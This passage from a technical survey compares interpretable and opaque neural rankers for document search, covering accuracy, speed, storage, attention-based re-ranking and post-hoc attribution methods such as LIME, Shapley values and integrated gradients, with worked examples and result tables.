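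Boytsov and colleagues conclude that many rankers had overfitted to the usual position of relevant passages. This is probably only part of the explanation for Model 1. BERT processes each chunk as a separate sequence, so it has no direct information about which chunk comes first, and the layer weights every position equally. The ranker could still learn to recognise the opening of a web page by its wording. But FarRelevant also surrounds the answer with unrelated passages, whereas the text around an answer on a real page is usually about the same subject. Boytsov and colleagues call such documents imperfect stand-ins for real ones.

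Unrelated text especially affects a layer that averages over all tokens. Suppose the relevant passage makes up 7 per cent of a document and has an average similarity of 0.20 to a query token, while the rest averages 0.02. The row average is then 0.033, which is lower than that of a document with no answer but a similarity of 0.04 throughout. MaxP avoids this by scoring a document only on its best passage.

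Averaging can't be the whole explanation either, because a PARADE variant that averages the classification vectors of all passages still reached 0.274 before further training. Moving the relevant passage within otherwise coherent documents would separate the two causes.

Changing the training data seems to reduce position bias in some models more than in others. *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* reports only limited success in removing the bias from the data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In* (2026) reports better results for dense retrievers, which represent each text by a single vector. Training them on evidence spread evenly over positions reduced their sensitivity to position by 57 to 87 per cent while their average accuracy remained competitive. Some models still kept a preference for certain positions that came from their architecture or pretraining.

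### Encoding the query and the document separately

BERT with Model 1 shows how a readable layer affects accuracy and speed when the encoder still reads the query and document together. To estimate the effect of encoding them separately, we can use a comparison by Boytsov and colleagues. They tested a PARADE Transformer against a modified version that encodes the query and the passages separately, then combines them with another Transformer. Neither ranker's score splits into token contributions, so the two differ in the encoder but not in how readable they are.

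| Test | Encoded together | Encoded separately | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (MRR) | 0.402 | 0.398 | 1% |
| TREC Deep Learning (nDCG@10) | 0.643 | 0.626 | 3% |
| Robust04, short queries (nDCG@20) | 0.494 | 0.450 | 9% |
| Robust04, long queries (nDCG@20) | 0.554 | 0.501 | 10% |

The loss may be larger on Robust04 because that collection has only 250 training queries, compared with 352,000 for MS MARCO. With so little data, a ranker probably has more trouble learning to compare two texts that the encoder processed separately. The modified ranker also has an extra network to train, so the measured loss may not come entirely from the separate encoding.

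ColBERT differs from BERT in both its encoder, which processes the query and document separately, and its last step, which computes the score with MaxSim. Boytsov and Kolter, citing the original ColBERT paper from 2020, report that ColBERT is 3 per cent less accurate than BERT when both re-rank the same candidates. That figure doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each change. Results for Model 1 suggest that most of it comes from the separate encoding, but Model 1 is a different layer from MaxSim.

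Among models that already encode the query and document separately, MaxSim doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. In the UIBK model, for example, the token part of the score did slightly better on NanoBEIR than the whole-text vector from the same encoder. The result might differ for two models trained independently.

Hofstätter and colleagues measured an MRR@10 of 0.314 on MS MARCO passages for the best version of the Transformer-Kernel model (TK), 16 per cent below BERT's 0.376. TK's encoder is also far smaller than BERT's, so this gap is weak evidence that kernel pooling reduces accuracy. When Boytsov and Kolter put kernels on top of a full BERT, together with the classification vector, MRR on passages was 0.421, only 1 per cent below plain BERT.

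| Comparison | Encoder | Last step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with Model 1 vs plain BERT | same | different | 0 to 1% |
| PARADE, separate vs joint encoding | different | similar, both opaque | 1 to 10% |
| ColBERT vs BERT | different | different | 3% |
| TK vs BERT | different and much smaller | different | 16% |

### Ranking under a time limit

Hofstätter and colleagues accepted TK's lower accuracy in exchange for speed. On a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, the two-layer version scored about four documents per millisecond, while BERT took about ten milliseconds to score one. The researchers argued that a search engine has a fixed amount of time per query, so a faster ranker can score more candidates. They gave every ranker the same amount of time to re-rank as many of BM25's results as it could.

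With a limit of 100 milliseconds per query on MS MARCO passages, BERT could re-rank only ten documents. Reordering ten documents can't bring a new one into the top ten, so its recall stayed at BM25's level. TK's recall was 40 per cent higher than BERT's, its nDCG@10 19 per cent higher and its MRR@10 10 per cent higher. BERT overtook TK on MRR@10 when the limit was raised to about 190 milliseconds, and on nDCG@10 at about 300 milliseconds.

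Those crossing points date from 2020. The test measured only GPU time, and on faster hardware BERT would score the same number of candidates in less time. The trade-off remains, because a more accurate ranker helps little if time runs out before it scores the relevant document.

Without a time limit, TK's losses depended on the kind of question. Hofstätter and colleagues grouped about 6,000 queries by subject and recorded the median position of the first relevant passage:

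| Type of query | BM25 | TK | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a single word | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Benefits or effects of prescriptions | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Symptoms of diseases | 59 | 9 | 5 |
| How long something is | 41 | 12 | 5 |
| All queries | 13 | 5 | 3 |

The readable ranker was as good as BERT for definitions of single words. It fell furthest behind on questions about length, perhaps because the answer is a number that has little in common with the words of the question.

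### Storage

Late interaction saves time by computing document embeddings in advance, but storing them makes the index large. A cross-encoder needs no stored vectors because it processes every candidate again for each query, and BERT with Model 1 works the same way. The exported Model 1 table also needs nothing stored per document beyond its words.

ColBERT's index is large because it stores one vector per token. MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages produce nearly 600 million embeddings of 128 numbers each, which take up about 150 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A single vector of 768 numbers per passage would take up about 14 gigabytes. For the 3.2 million full documents, which average 1,400 tokens each, ColBERT's embeddings would fill more than a terabyte. Current models such as ColBERT-Zero and GTE-ModernColBERT also store one vector per token, so the same arithmetic applies, although compression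 can reduce the total considerably.

Storing fewer vectors can both shrink the index and shorten the explanation. ColBERTer's merging and gating removed 60 per cent of the vectors with no loss in MRR@10.

SPLADE stores word weights instead of vectors, so its output fits into the same kind of index that keyword search uses. Systems often use it to fetch candidates, then re-rank them with a stronger model. *A Thorough Comparison of Cross-Encoders and LLMs for Reranking SPLADE* (2024) found that different cross-encoders were hard to tell apart when re-ranking SPLADE's candidates on MS MARCO. On other collections, the type of model and the number of candidates affected the results. The cross-encoders were also very competitive with re-rankers based on large language models, including GPT-4.

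When a cross-encoder reranks SPLADE's results, the ranking is only partly readable. SPLADE's weights can explain why a document reached the shortlist, but the cross-encoder determines the final order.

### Attention scores against written rankings

RankGPT and in-context re-ranking (ICR) are two ways to get a ranking from the same large language model. RankGPT prompts the model to write out the candidates in order, while ICR adds up the attention that the query gives to each document. Chen and colleagues compared them on two sets of TREC queries and nine BEIR datasets, using each to re-rank BM25's top 100 results without any training.

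With Llama-3.1-8B, ICR's nDCG@10 was 60.4 and RankGPT's 52.0 when every query counted equally (the micro-average). When every dataset counted equally (the macro-average), the scores were 49.1 and 48.6. Most of the difference between the two averages comes from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with far more queries than most of the others:

| Dataset | RankGPT | ICR |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 66.7 | 84.5 |
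| SciFact (scientific claims) | 68.4 | 76.1 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 31.5 | 38.1 |
| Natural Questions | 51.1 | 51.2 |
| DBPedia (entities) | 41.4 | 35.3 |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | 63.9 | 51.9 |

ICR is much better at some tasks and much worse at others. Its lead on FEVER was largest for claims that the relevant passage contradicts. Chen and colleagues blame the DBPedia result on irrelevant documents that share many words with the query. For TREC, they suspect that Llama was trained on re-ranking data from MS MARCO, which would help it write rankings but might distort its attention.

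Some of RankGPT's weakness comes from badly formatted output. With Mistral-7B, only 34 per cent of its answers were usable rankings, and its macro-average was no better than BM25's 40.1. ICR reached 46.6 with the same model, because adding up attention always produces a complete ranking. On questions that require combining several passages, ICR with Llama put 71.6 per cent of the relevant passages in the top five, compared with 69.4 per cent for RankGPT.

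ICR took over 60 per cent less time per query than RankGPT when Chen and colleagues tested both on 300 SciFact queries, with documents cut to 100 words, on one graphics card. RankGPT works through long lists in overlapping windows of 20 candidates, so it has to generate text nine times to rank 100 candidates. ICR runs the model twice, and the second run reuses most of the computation from the first. ICR's real advantage may be larger, since RankGPT ran on faster software.

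Chen and colleagues mention a generative ranker called FIRST that is faster than RankGPT. It needs only one run because it sorts the candidates by the probabilities of the first token the model would write. However, it requires fine-tuning, and its single-letter labels limit the number of candidates.

### ICR's successors in 2026

ICR's advantage over RankGPT doesn't hold for every model. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They re-ranked BM25's top 40 results and averaged nDCG@10 over 11 datasets. BM25 alone scored 38.84.

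| Method | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankGPT | 37.95 | 41.17 | 44.89 |
| ICR, all heads | 39.18 | 41.35 | 40.06 |
| Query-focused heads | 40.46 | 41.93 | 44.67 |
| Contrastive heads | 41.14 | 42.58 | 44.31 |
| HeadRank, trained heads | 44.56 | 46.05 | 46.73 |

RankGPT improved steadily with model size, while ICR did worse with 4 billion parameters than with 1.7 billion. A larger model has more heads that play no part in finding relevant text, which may explain why selecting heads helped most at 4 billion. With selected heads, the readable score was 0.2 to 0.6 points below RankGPT's. None of these methods changes the model's weights, so this gap is probably the fairest estimate of the accuracy lost by reading attention instead of a written answer.

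Wang and colleagues trained HeadRank on 211 queries and RankGPT on none, so HeadRank's lead doesn't show that attention ranks better. The averages also combine datasets with very different results. With 4 billion parameters, RankGPT scored 63.58 on the 2019 TREC queries, while the query-focused heads scored 57.45. On FEVER, the heads scored 69.82 and RankGPT scored 62.18. ICR with Llama showed the same pattern.

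Yan and colleagues compared trained rankers, including their own RE3RANK. Each ranker reordered the same 50 candidates on nine benchmarks, ranging from Wikipedia questions to long conversations.

| Ranker | Parameters | How it ranks | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage search | 8 billion | one vector per text | 70.3 |
| ReasonRank | 32 billion | writes reasoning, then a ranking | 78.3 |
| QRRanker | 4 billion | attention from the question | 79.1 |
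| RE3RANK | 0.6 billion | attention from a reasoning trace | 79.7 |
| RE3RANK | 4 billion | attention from a reasoning trace | 82.2 |

QRRanker was the best of the 11 existing rankers in the test. It was about five points ahead of the Qwen3-Reranker model of the same size, which scores each document separately. So on this material, rankers with a readable last step were more accurate than much larger opaque ones.

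That advantage may not carry over to ordinary web search. Yan and colleagues trained RE3RANK on 38,000 questions, some from MuSiQue and NarrativeQA, which also supplied two of the nine benchmarks. Many of the questions need evidence from several passages, which favours a ranker that reads all candidates together over one that scores them separately. In late August 2026, the best public model on the multilingual leaderboard mentioned earlier was Zhong and colleagues' opaque cross-encoder.

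RE3RANK also loses some of the speed that made attention scores attractive, because it must generate a reasoning trace before it can score anything. QRRanker generates no trace and scores 3.1 points lower with the same number of parameters.

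## Explaining a ranker after the fact, compared with reading the score

Post-hoc attribution leaves the ranker unchanged, so it works on the most accurate opaque models and doesn't reduce ranking quality. It takes extra time, because most methods run the ranker many times on altered text. The choice of how to alter the text can also change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that a result means little unless they are stated with it.

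The examples below return to the query "shingles symptoms" and document A ("rash shingles pain the"), with the same invented similarities as before:

| Document A | rash | shingles | pain | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **shingles** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **symptoms** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

MaxSim adds the largest cell in each row, so A scores 0.78. Document B ("roof shingles repair the") scores 0.60. The embeddings are context-free, so deleting a word from A only removes its column.

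### Local surrogate models: LIME, EXS and LIRME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to an opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single text. The simple model *g* should predict the opaque model's output *f* for many altered versions *x*′ of the text *x*. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, write the objective as

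$$\min_g\;\sum_{x'}\pi_x(x')\,\big(f(x')-g(x')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here π*ₓ* gives more weight to versions close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated models. If *g* is linear, its weights are the explanation.

Singh and Anand (2018), in *EXS*, adapted LIME to search engines in four steps:

1. Remove random words from the document, and repeat this to get 2,000 altered versions.
2. Score every version with the ranker.
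3. Convert each score into a probability that the version is relevant.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the words that remain, and show its weights as a bar chart.

LIME needs step 3 because it was designed for classifiers. EXS offers three conversions. The simplest gives a version the value 1 if it scores above the document at rank *k*, and 0 otherwise. Another divides the version's score by the top document's score, capped at 1. The last uses the rank the version would have in the list.

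To explain why A ranks above B, EXS sets *k* to B's rank. In the example, A stays above B only if it keeps "shingles" and at least one of "pain" and "rash" (counting a tie as a loss). A least-squares fit to all 16 subsets of A's words, equally weighted, gives "shingles" a weight of 0.75, "pain" and "rash" 0.25 each, and "the" zero. In the ranker's own score, "shingles" adds 0.50 to both documents, and A's lead comes entirely from "symptoms". The two results are consistent because LIME's weights show which words A has to keep to stay ahead, while the score-level contributions show where A gains on B.

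LIRME, another version of LIME for rankers, weights each altered version of a document by its distance from the original. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) gives the formula as exp(−dist²/*h*), where a small *h* makes the fit depend almost entirely on versions that lack very few words. In the example, a very small *h* leaves only the versions with one word deleted. Deleting "shingles" puts A behind B, but deleting "pain" or "rash" alone doesn't, so the weights of "pain" and "rash" both fall from 0.25 to zero. The width of the neighbourhood is a setting of the explanation method, and nothing in the ranker determines it.

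### Shapley values and the maximum

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Applied to text, it imagines adding the tokens one at a time and gives each token its average gain over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* tokens, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only the tokens in *S* are present. The values sum to the full score minus the score with no tokens.

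In the "symptoms" row, the similarities are 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02, and MaxSim's amount is the largest of them. If an absent token counts as 0, the Shapley values follow without going through every order:

- All four tokens reach 0.02, so each gets a quarter of it, or 0.005.
- "Pain", "rash" and "shingles" reach 0.10, so they share the next 0.08 and get 0.027 each.
- "Pain" and "rash" reach 0.20 and share the next 0.10.
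- Only "pain" reaches 0.28, so it gets the last 0.08.

The Shapley values are about 0.162 for "pain", 0.082 for "rash", 0.032 for "shingles" and 0.005 for "the". MaxSim's own split gives all 0.28 to "pain". Both splits add up to the score, so knowing the whole formula doesn't settle how to divide the credit. They differ because "rash" would be the best match if "pain" were missing. Shapley values give "rash" credit for that, whereas MaxSim's split credits only the actual best match.

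A readable layer makes Shapley values quick to compute at the level of the score, because sorting each row of the match matrix is enough. For an opaque ranker, the exact calculation needs a score for every subset of tokens, and a text of twenty tokens has 2²⁰ subsets, or 1,048,576. Boytsov and Kolter measured BERT's speed at about 15 seconds per thousand passages. At that speed, explaining one such text would take over four hours.

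### DeepSHAP and the empty document

DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values without trying the subsets. It runs the network on the real text and on a reference text, compares the activations, and passes the differences back from the score to the words. In image recognition, the reference is often a black image. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, asked what the equivalent would be for a document. They kept the query unchanged and tried five kinds of reference document:

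- tokens that the model doesn't know
- very common words
- words unlikely to occur in the best thousand results
- a random document from outside those results
- a random document from the bottom of those results

One study tested three early neural rankers, including DRMM, on the top three documents for each of 50 difficult Robust04 queries. The words selected with different reference documents mostly overlapped by less than 50 per cent. For example, two references were used to explain DRMM's score for the query "cult lifestyles" and an article about clashes at a Nigerian university. "Cult" came first with both, but the other top words included "followers" and "fraternities" when the reference consisted of unknown tokens, and "numbers", "english" and "college" when it was a document from the bottom of the results.

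Fernando and colleagues also checked how many of LIME's ten most important words appeared among DeepSHAP's top 50. Depending on the reference, the share was 64 to 89 per cent for DRMM and 58 to 64 per cent for PACRR-DRMM, which also matches phrases. No reference was best for all three rankers. LIME's linear models predicted the rankers' outputs with over 90 per cent accuracy, but that doesn't prove LIME's words were the ones the rankers relied on, so the comparison measures only how far the two methods agree.

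DRMM's formula would have allowed a stricter check. Two document words that fall in the same bin for every query word affect the score in the same way, so an attribution that gives them different credit must be wrong.

### Explaining the order of a whole list

EXS explains one document at a time, but a ranker outputs an ordered list. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) therefore applies Shapley values to the whole list. It hides the same features in all candidates at once, replacing them with values from other data, and ranks the list again. The *f* in the Shapley formula is Kendall's tau between the new order and the original. Tau compares every pair of documents and runs from 1 (all pairs in the same order) to −1 (all reversed). Heuss and colleagues designed the method for rankers with numerical inputs, such as a job applicant's grades and experience.

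Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, use words as features. They hide words by deleting them from the query and all candidates, and measure the new order by nDCG instead of tau. Without human relevance judgments, they use the ranker's own scores as the degrees of relevance. They prove that their attributions are the only ones with four desirable properties, such as adding up to the total change in nDCG, and object that RankingSHAP lacks these properties. But RankingSHAP's values, if computed exactly, add up to the total change in tau, so the real disagreement is about which number to explain.

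That choice matters because tau weights all positions equally. In a list of ten, swapping either the top two documents or the bottom two lowers tau from 1 to 0.956. With the usual discount for lower positions, swapping the top two lowers nDCG about 30 times as much as swapping the bottom two, given the same gap in relevance.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on 250 queries per collection. They kept the seven most important words from each explanation, sorted the documents by the total weight of the words they contain, and compared this order with the ranker's. The table shows the average tau on MS MARCO:

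| Method | BM25, top 10 | BM25, top 100 | BERT, top 10 | BERT, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| EXS | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| RankSHAP | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

Rank-LIME is a version of LIME for whole lists. A tau of 0.59 means that about one pair of documents in five is in the wrong order. RankSHAP's published results for BERT and for T5, another language model, are exactly the same on Robust04 as on MS MARCO. This looks like a copying error, so the Robust04 results add little.

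The BM25 columns show how much this kind of explanation leaves out. BM25's own sum reproduces its ranking perfectly, but the best explanation reaches only 0.63. The explanation gives each word one weight for the whole list and checks only whether a document contains the word. It therefore has almost nothing to sort by when all ten documents contain both query words, while BM25 also uses word counts and document length.

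In a user study, 30 people saw sets of five passages with bar charts of the attributions and tried to reconstruct BERT's order. Their average tau was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP and 0.23 with random attributions. Since tau was above zero even with random attributions, people seem to have also judged the passages for themselves, so only the gain over 0.23 can come from the explanations.

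### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace deletion with a gradual change. The method moves from a reference input *x*′ to the real input *x* in small steps, and at each step it measures how strongly the score responds to each coordinate:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). For text, the coordinates are those of the token embeddings at the network's input, and a token's attribution is the sum of its coordinates' attributions.

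*Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (2025) applies the method to rankers that represent each text by a single vector. The reference consists of padding tokens, which normally fill unused positions. The study replaces only the query with padding to explain the query side, and only the document to explain the document side. To explain a ranking, it sums each token's attributions over the top results.

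Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are exact. If all similarities in A's "symptoms" row grow in proportion from zero to their real values, "pain" is the best match throughout, so integrated gradients give it the full 0.28. The table compares this with the other methods, using an equally weighted LIME fit to the raw amounts over all 16 combinations:

| Token | MaxSim's split | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | LIME | Loss when deleted |
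|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.08 |
| rash | 0 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0 |
| shingles | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0 |
| **Sum (before rounding)** | **0.28** | **0.28** | **0.28** | **0.25** | **0.08** |

None of these columns contains a mistake. Such disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

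### Token pairs in dual encoders

A dual encoder turns the query and the document into one vector each and compares only these vectors, so it has no match matrix to read. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, reconstruct one by extending integrated gradients to two inputs. For texts *a* and *b* with references *r_a* and *r_b*, the attribution for input coordinates *i* and *j* is

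$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,\big(J_a^{\top}J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j$$

The matrix *J_a* records how each coordinate of one text's final vector responds to each input coordinate, averaged over *N* steps from the reference to the real text. *J_b* does the same for the other text. Summing over each token's coordinates gives a table with one value per token pair.

The table adds up to the score only if every text scores zero with the reference. Möller and colleagues therefore subtract the reference's vector from every text vector, replace the cosine with a dot product and fine-tune the model again. For their best model, this lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 87.6 to 85.9. So this post-hoc method changes the model and loses some accuracy, much as adding a readable layer can. A later version needs no changes to the model, and *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*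 describes that version's results as approximate but sufficiently correlated with the exact ones.

Attributing the score to earlier layers takes more steps. For that best model, Möller and colleagues got an average error of about 0.005 with 50 steps when they attributed the score to the embeddings at layer 9. At layer 7, they needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and the results for earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500.

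A display of the strongest pairs can also mislead. Across 1,000 test examples, the strongest 5 per cent of pairs added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. To bring it below 5 points, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78 per cent of all pairs. With MaxSim, just one pair per query token accounts for the entire score.

### Absent text and model runs

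| Method | What stands for absent text | Runs of the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting single words | the text without the word | one per word, plus the original |
| EXS | the text without random words | 2,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 tokens | the text without each subset | 1,048,576 |
| DeepSHAP | a reference document | one forward and one backward pass per reference |
| RankSHAP, as tested | query and candidates without the words | 5,000 for each candidate |
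| Integrated gradients | padding tokens | one forward and one backward pass per step |
| Möller's token pairs | padding tokens | 50 to over 2,500 steps per text |
| Readable layer | nothing | one |

At 15 milliseconds per passage, EXS would take half a minute to explain one result. RankSHAP would take about 12 minutes for a list of ten and two hours for a list of a hundred.

Deciding how to represent removed text is a harder problem to fix than speed. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing the missing features with reference values and averaging over realistic inputs that contain the remaining features. The two methods give the same result only if the features are independent, and words in a text are not. Deleting words is simpler, but a ranker trained on normal sentences may respond unpredictably to the fragments that remain.

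A readable layer avoids the problem when it splits a single score, although explaining why a document ranks high still takes a reference document.

### Measuring faithfulness

If explanations disagree, an obvious next step is to measure which one is most faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this can just move the disagreement elsewhere. They compare three established measures, two of which apply to a set *R* of selected words:

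$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here *x^R* contains only the selected words, and *x*^∖*R* contains the rest. A good selection keeps the score high by itself, so low sufficiency values are better. Removing a good selection lowers the score a lot, so high comprehensiveness values are better.

Suppose one explanation of document A's MaxSim score selects "rash" and another selects "pain":

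| Selected word | Score of the word alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rash | 0.40 | **0.38** | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| pain | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.70 | **0.08** |

"Rash" scores highest on sufficiency because it matches both query words fairly well. "Pain" scores highest on comprehensiveness because the other words can fully replace "rash" but not "pain".

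The third measure, infidelity, tests the size of the attributions. It alters the input at random, uses the attributions φ to predict the change in score, and averages the squared errors:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The result depends on the kind of alteration *I*. For the "symptoms" row, deleting one of the four tokens at random gives an infidelity of 0.0100 for MaxSim's own split and 0.0036 for the Shapley values, so the Shapley values look more faithful. But if we lower one similarity by 1 per cent, only MaxSim's split predicts every change perfectly.

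Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that the rest depends on what the explanation is for. For example, a lawyer who wants a passage that justifies a search result needs sufficiency, while an auditor checking whether a ranker depends on an applicant's gender would care more about comprehensiveness.

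Comparing faithfulness between two rankers, such as a readable and an opaque one, is also difficult because the measure can favour the model that relies on fewer features. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, tested a common version of comprehensiveness on two linear models whose true attributions are known. This version removes features one by one, most important first, and averages the drops from the original score. One model has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its score falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The other has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and its average is 0.90. The second gets a better result even though both explanations are perfect.

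On one dataset of real text, the best achievable value averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared models in this way. They correct for this by rescaling each result between the worst and best values possible for that model and text. Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order of the words, so they use an approximate search for longer texts.

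Another kind of test checks whether an explanation credits something irrelevant. Tan and colleagues added a feature to the test data that followed the model's output but had played no useful part in training, and found that LIME and Shapley methods often gave it credit. In the text tests, the added feature was a word such as "peach". These tests are weaker evidence than those on tables of numbers, because the added word becomes part of the language model's input and may actually affect its output.

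### Rudin's argument for transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision has serious consequences, people should use a model that is interpretable in itself and not rely on post-hoc explanations at all. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice and medicine, but legal and medical search can have serious consequences too.

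Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In a project to predict power failures in New York, the algorithms she compared differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, and she allows that some fields may need a black box, though she hasn't encountered such a field. Search text is not structured data of this kind, and BM25 is far less accurate than BERT. Adding a Model 1 layer to BERT lowers accuracy by at most 1 per cent, which seems to support her, but the encoder remains opaque. Anand and colleagues reply that full transparency is hard to combine with competitive accuracy in neural models, and that most rankers described as interpretable by design are only partly so.

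Anand and colleagues also describe a user study that compared EXS with ExDocS, a system that re-ranks documents by interpretable features. Users considered the two equally complete and transparent but found ExDocS more interpretable. However, ExDocS ranked documents less well.

Rudin argues that any post-hoc explanation must be unfaithful to the model in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. This argument applies well to LIME, which builds a substitute for the ranker. It applies less well to an exact Shapley value, which measures only a defined property of the ranker and can do so correctly.

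Rudin's stronger point is that an explanation can predict a model's output using features the model doesn't use. For example, it might attribute a prediction of rearrest to race when the model uses only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. But a readable layer can mislead in a similar way, by giving the token "of" credit for information about shingles.

**Explanations leave out too much.** Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps are almost identical, so they show which parts of the image the network used but not why it chose a label. Highlighting "shingles" in documents A and B would be just as uninformative. Comparing the highlighted amounts between the two documents helps, whether they come from a formula or from LIME.

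**Users need to add their own knowledge.** A judge who can't see inside a risk score may not know whether it already includes the seriousness of the crime, so can't adjust for it. The exported Model 1 table meets this need because people can edit its entries, but a Model 1 layer on top of BERT doesn't.

A black box with a separate explanation gives people two models to check, and the added complexity causes errors. A readable layer needs no second model, but a fault in the encoder is as hard to find as in any cross-encoder.

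Rudin's argument therefore supports BM25 and the exported table much more strongly than a readable layer on a deep encoder, where only the last step is transparent. Which methods count as transparent is also open to dispute. Saha and colleagues cite researchers who consider *k*-means clustering, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, opaque because its boundaries depend on combinations of features.

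### Continuing the split through the encoder

Since the last step is exact and the encoder is opaque, one option is to read the score first and apply a post-hoc method only to the rest. For a MaxSim ranker with contextualised embeddings, this could work as follows:

1. Read the contribution of one matching pair, such as 0.08 for "of" in the query and "shingles" in the document.
2. Keep this pair fixed and use integrated gradients to divide the 0.08 among the words of the query, with padding as the reference.
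3. Do the same for the words of the document.

If step 2 attributes most of the 0.08 to the query word "shingles", the display can show that most of the credit under "of" came from this neighbouring word. The pair of query and document tokens has to stay fixed because another document token might become the best match partway between the padding and the real query. The parts add up to 0.08 minus the pair's score when padding replaces the query.

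Möller and colleagues' results suggest that it is worth attributing scores to a layer even slightly earlier than the encoder's final embeddings. When they used the final embeddings, 95 per cent of the attributions were positive. At layer 11, 38 per cent were negative. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed a sentence's meaning and lowered its similarity to another sentence, but the attributions showed this effect only at layer 11. They tested sentence similarity, not search, so the proportions may differ for rankers.

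A form of integrated gradients can also attribute the score to single neurons, and Vast and colleagues used it to study cross-encoders. At each step from the reference to the real input, the method multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the effect of that change on the output.

### Activation patching

Gradients estimate what a component contributes, while activation patching changes the component and measures the result. van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, used it to find where a dual encoder called TAS-B registers repeated query words. They ran the model three times:

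1. Score a document with a meaningless filler word added to the end.
2. Score the same document with a query word added instead, and save all internal values.
3. Score the first version again, but replace the output of one attention head with the value saved in step 2.

The effect of the head is the share of the score difference that the replacement restores:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{query word}}-s_{\text{filler}}}$$

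Three of TAS-B's 72 attention heads, all in its first three layers, accounted for most of the effect that van Marken and Petcu could trace to single heads. An earlier study had found four such heads. In two of the three, the added word mainly attended to other occurrences of the same word. The heads mattered for documents near the top of the ranking but hardly at all for those near the bottom.

The result depends on the test text. When van Marken and Petcu put the query word at the beginning of the document, the same three heads had a negative effect. They also used the 100 queries for which adding a word changed the scores most, so the heads may matter less for ordinary queries. Patching gives good evidence that a component affects the score, but it doesn't divide a page's score among its words.

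### IMRNNs: naming a change in the embeddings

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026), in *IMRNNs*, add a small readable part to an existing dual encoder instead of replacing its last step. The encoder stays fixed. A matrix *P* reduces its vectors from 1,024 to 256 numbers, and a small network turns the query into a matrix *W_q* and a vector *b_q* that adjust every document vector *d*:

$$d_{\text{mod}}=W_q\,P\,d+b_q,\qquad \Delta d=d_{\text{mod}}-P\,d$$

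A second network uses an average over the documents to adjust the query vector. The score is the cosine between the adjusted vectors. Saxena and colleagues report an average nDCG 6.35 per cent higher than that of competing methods on seven BEIR datasets.

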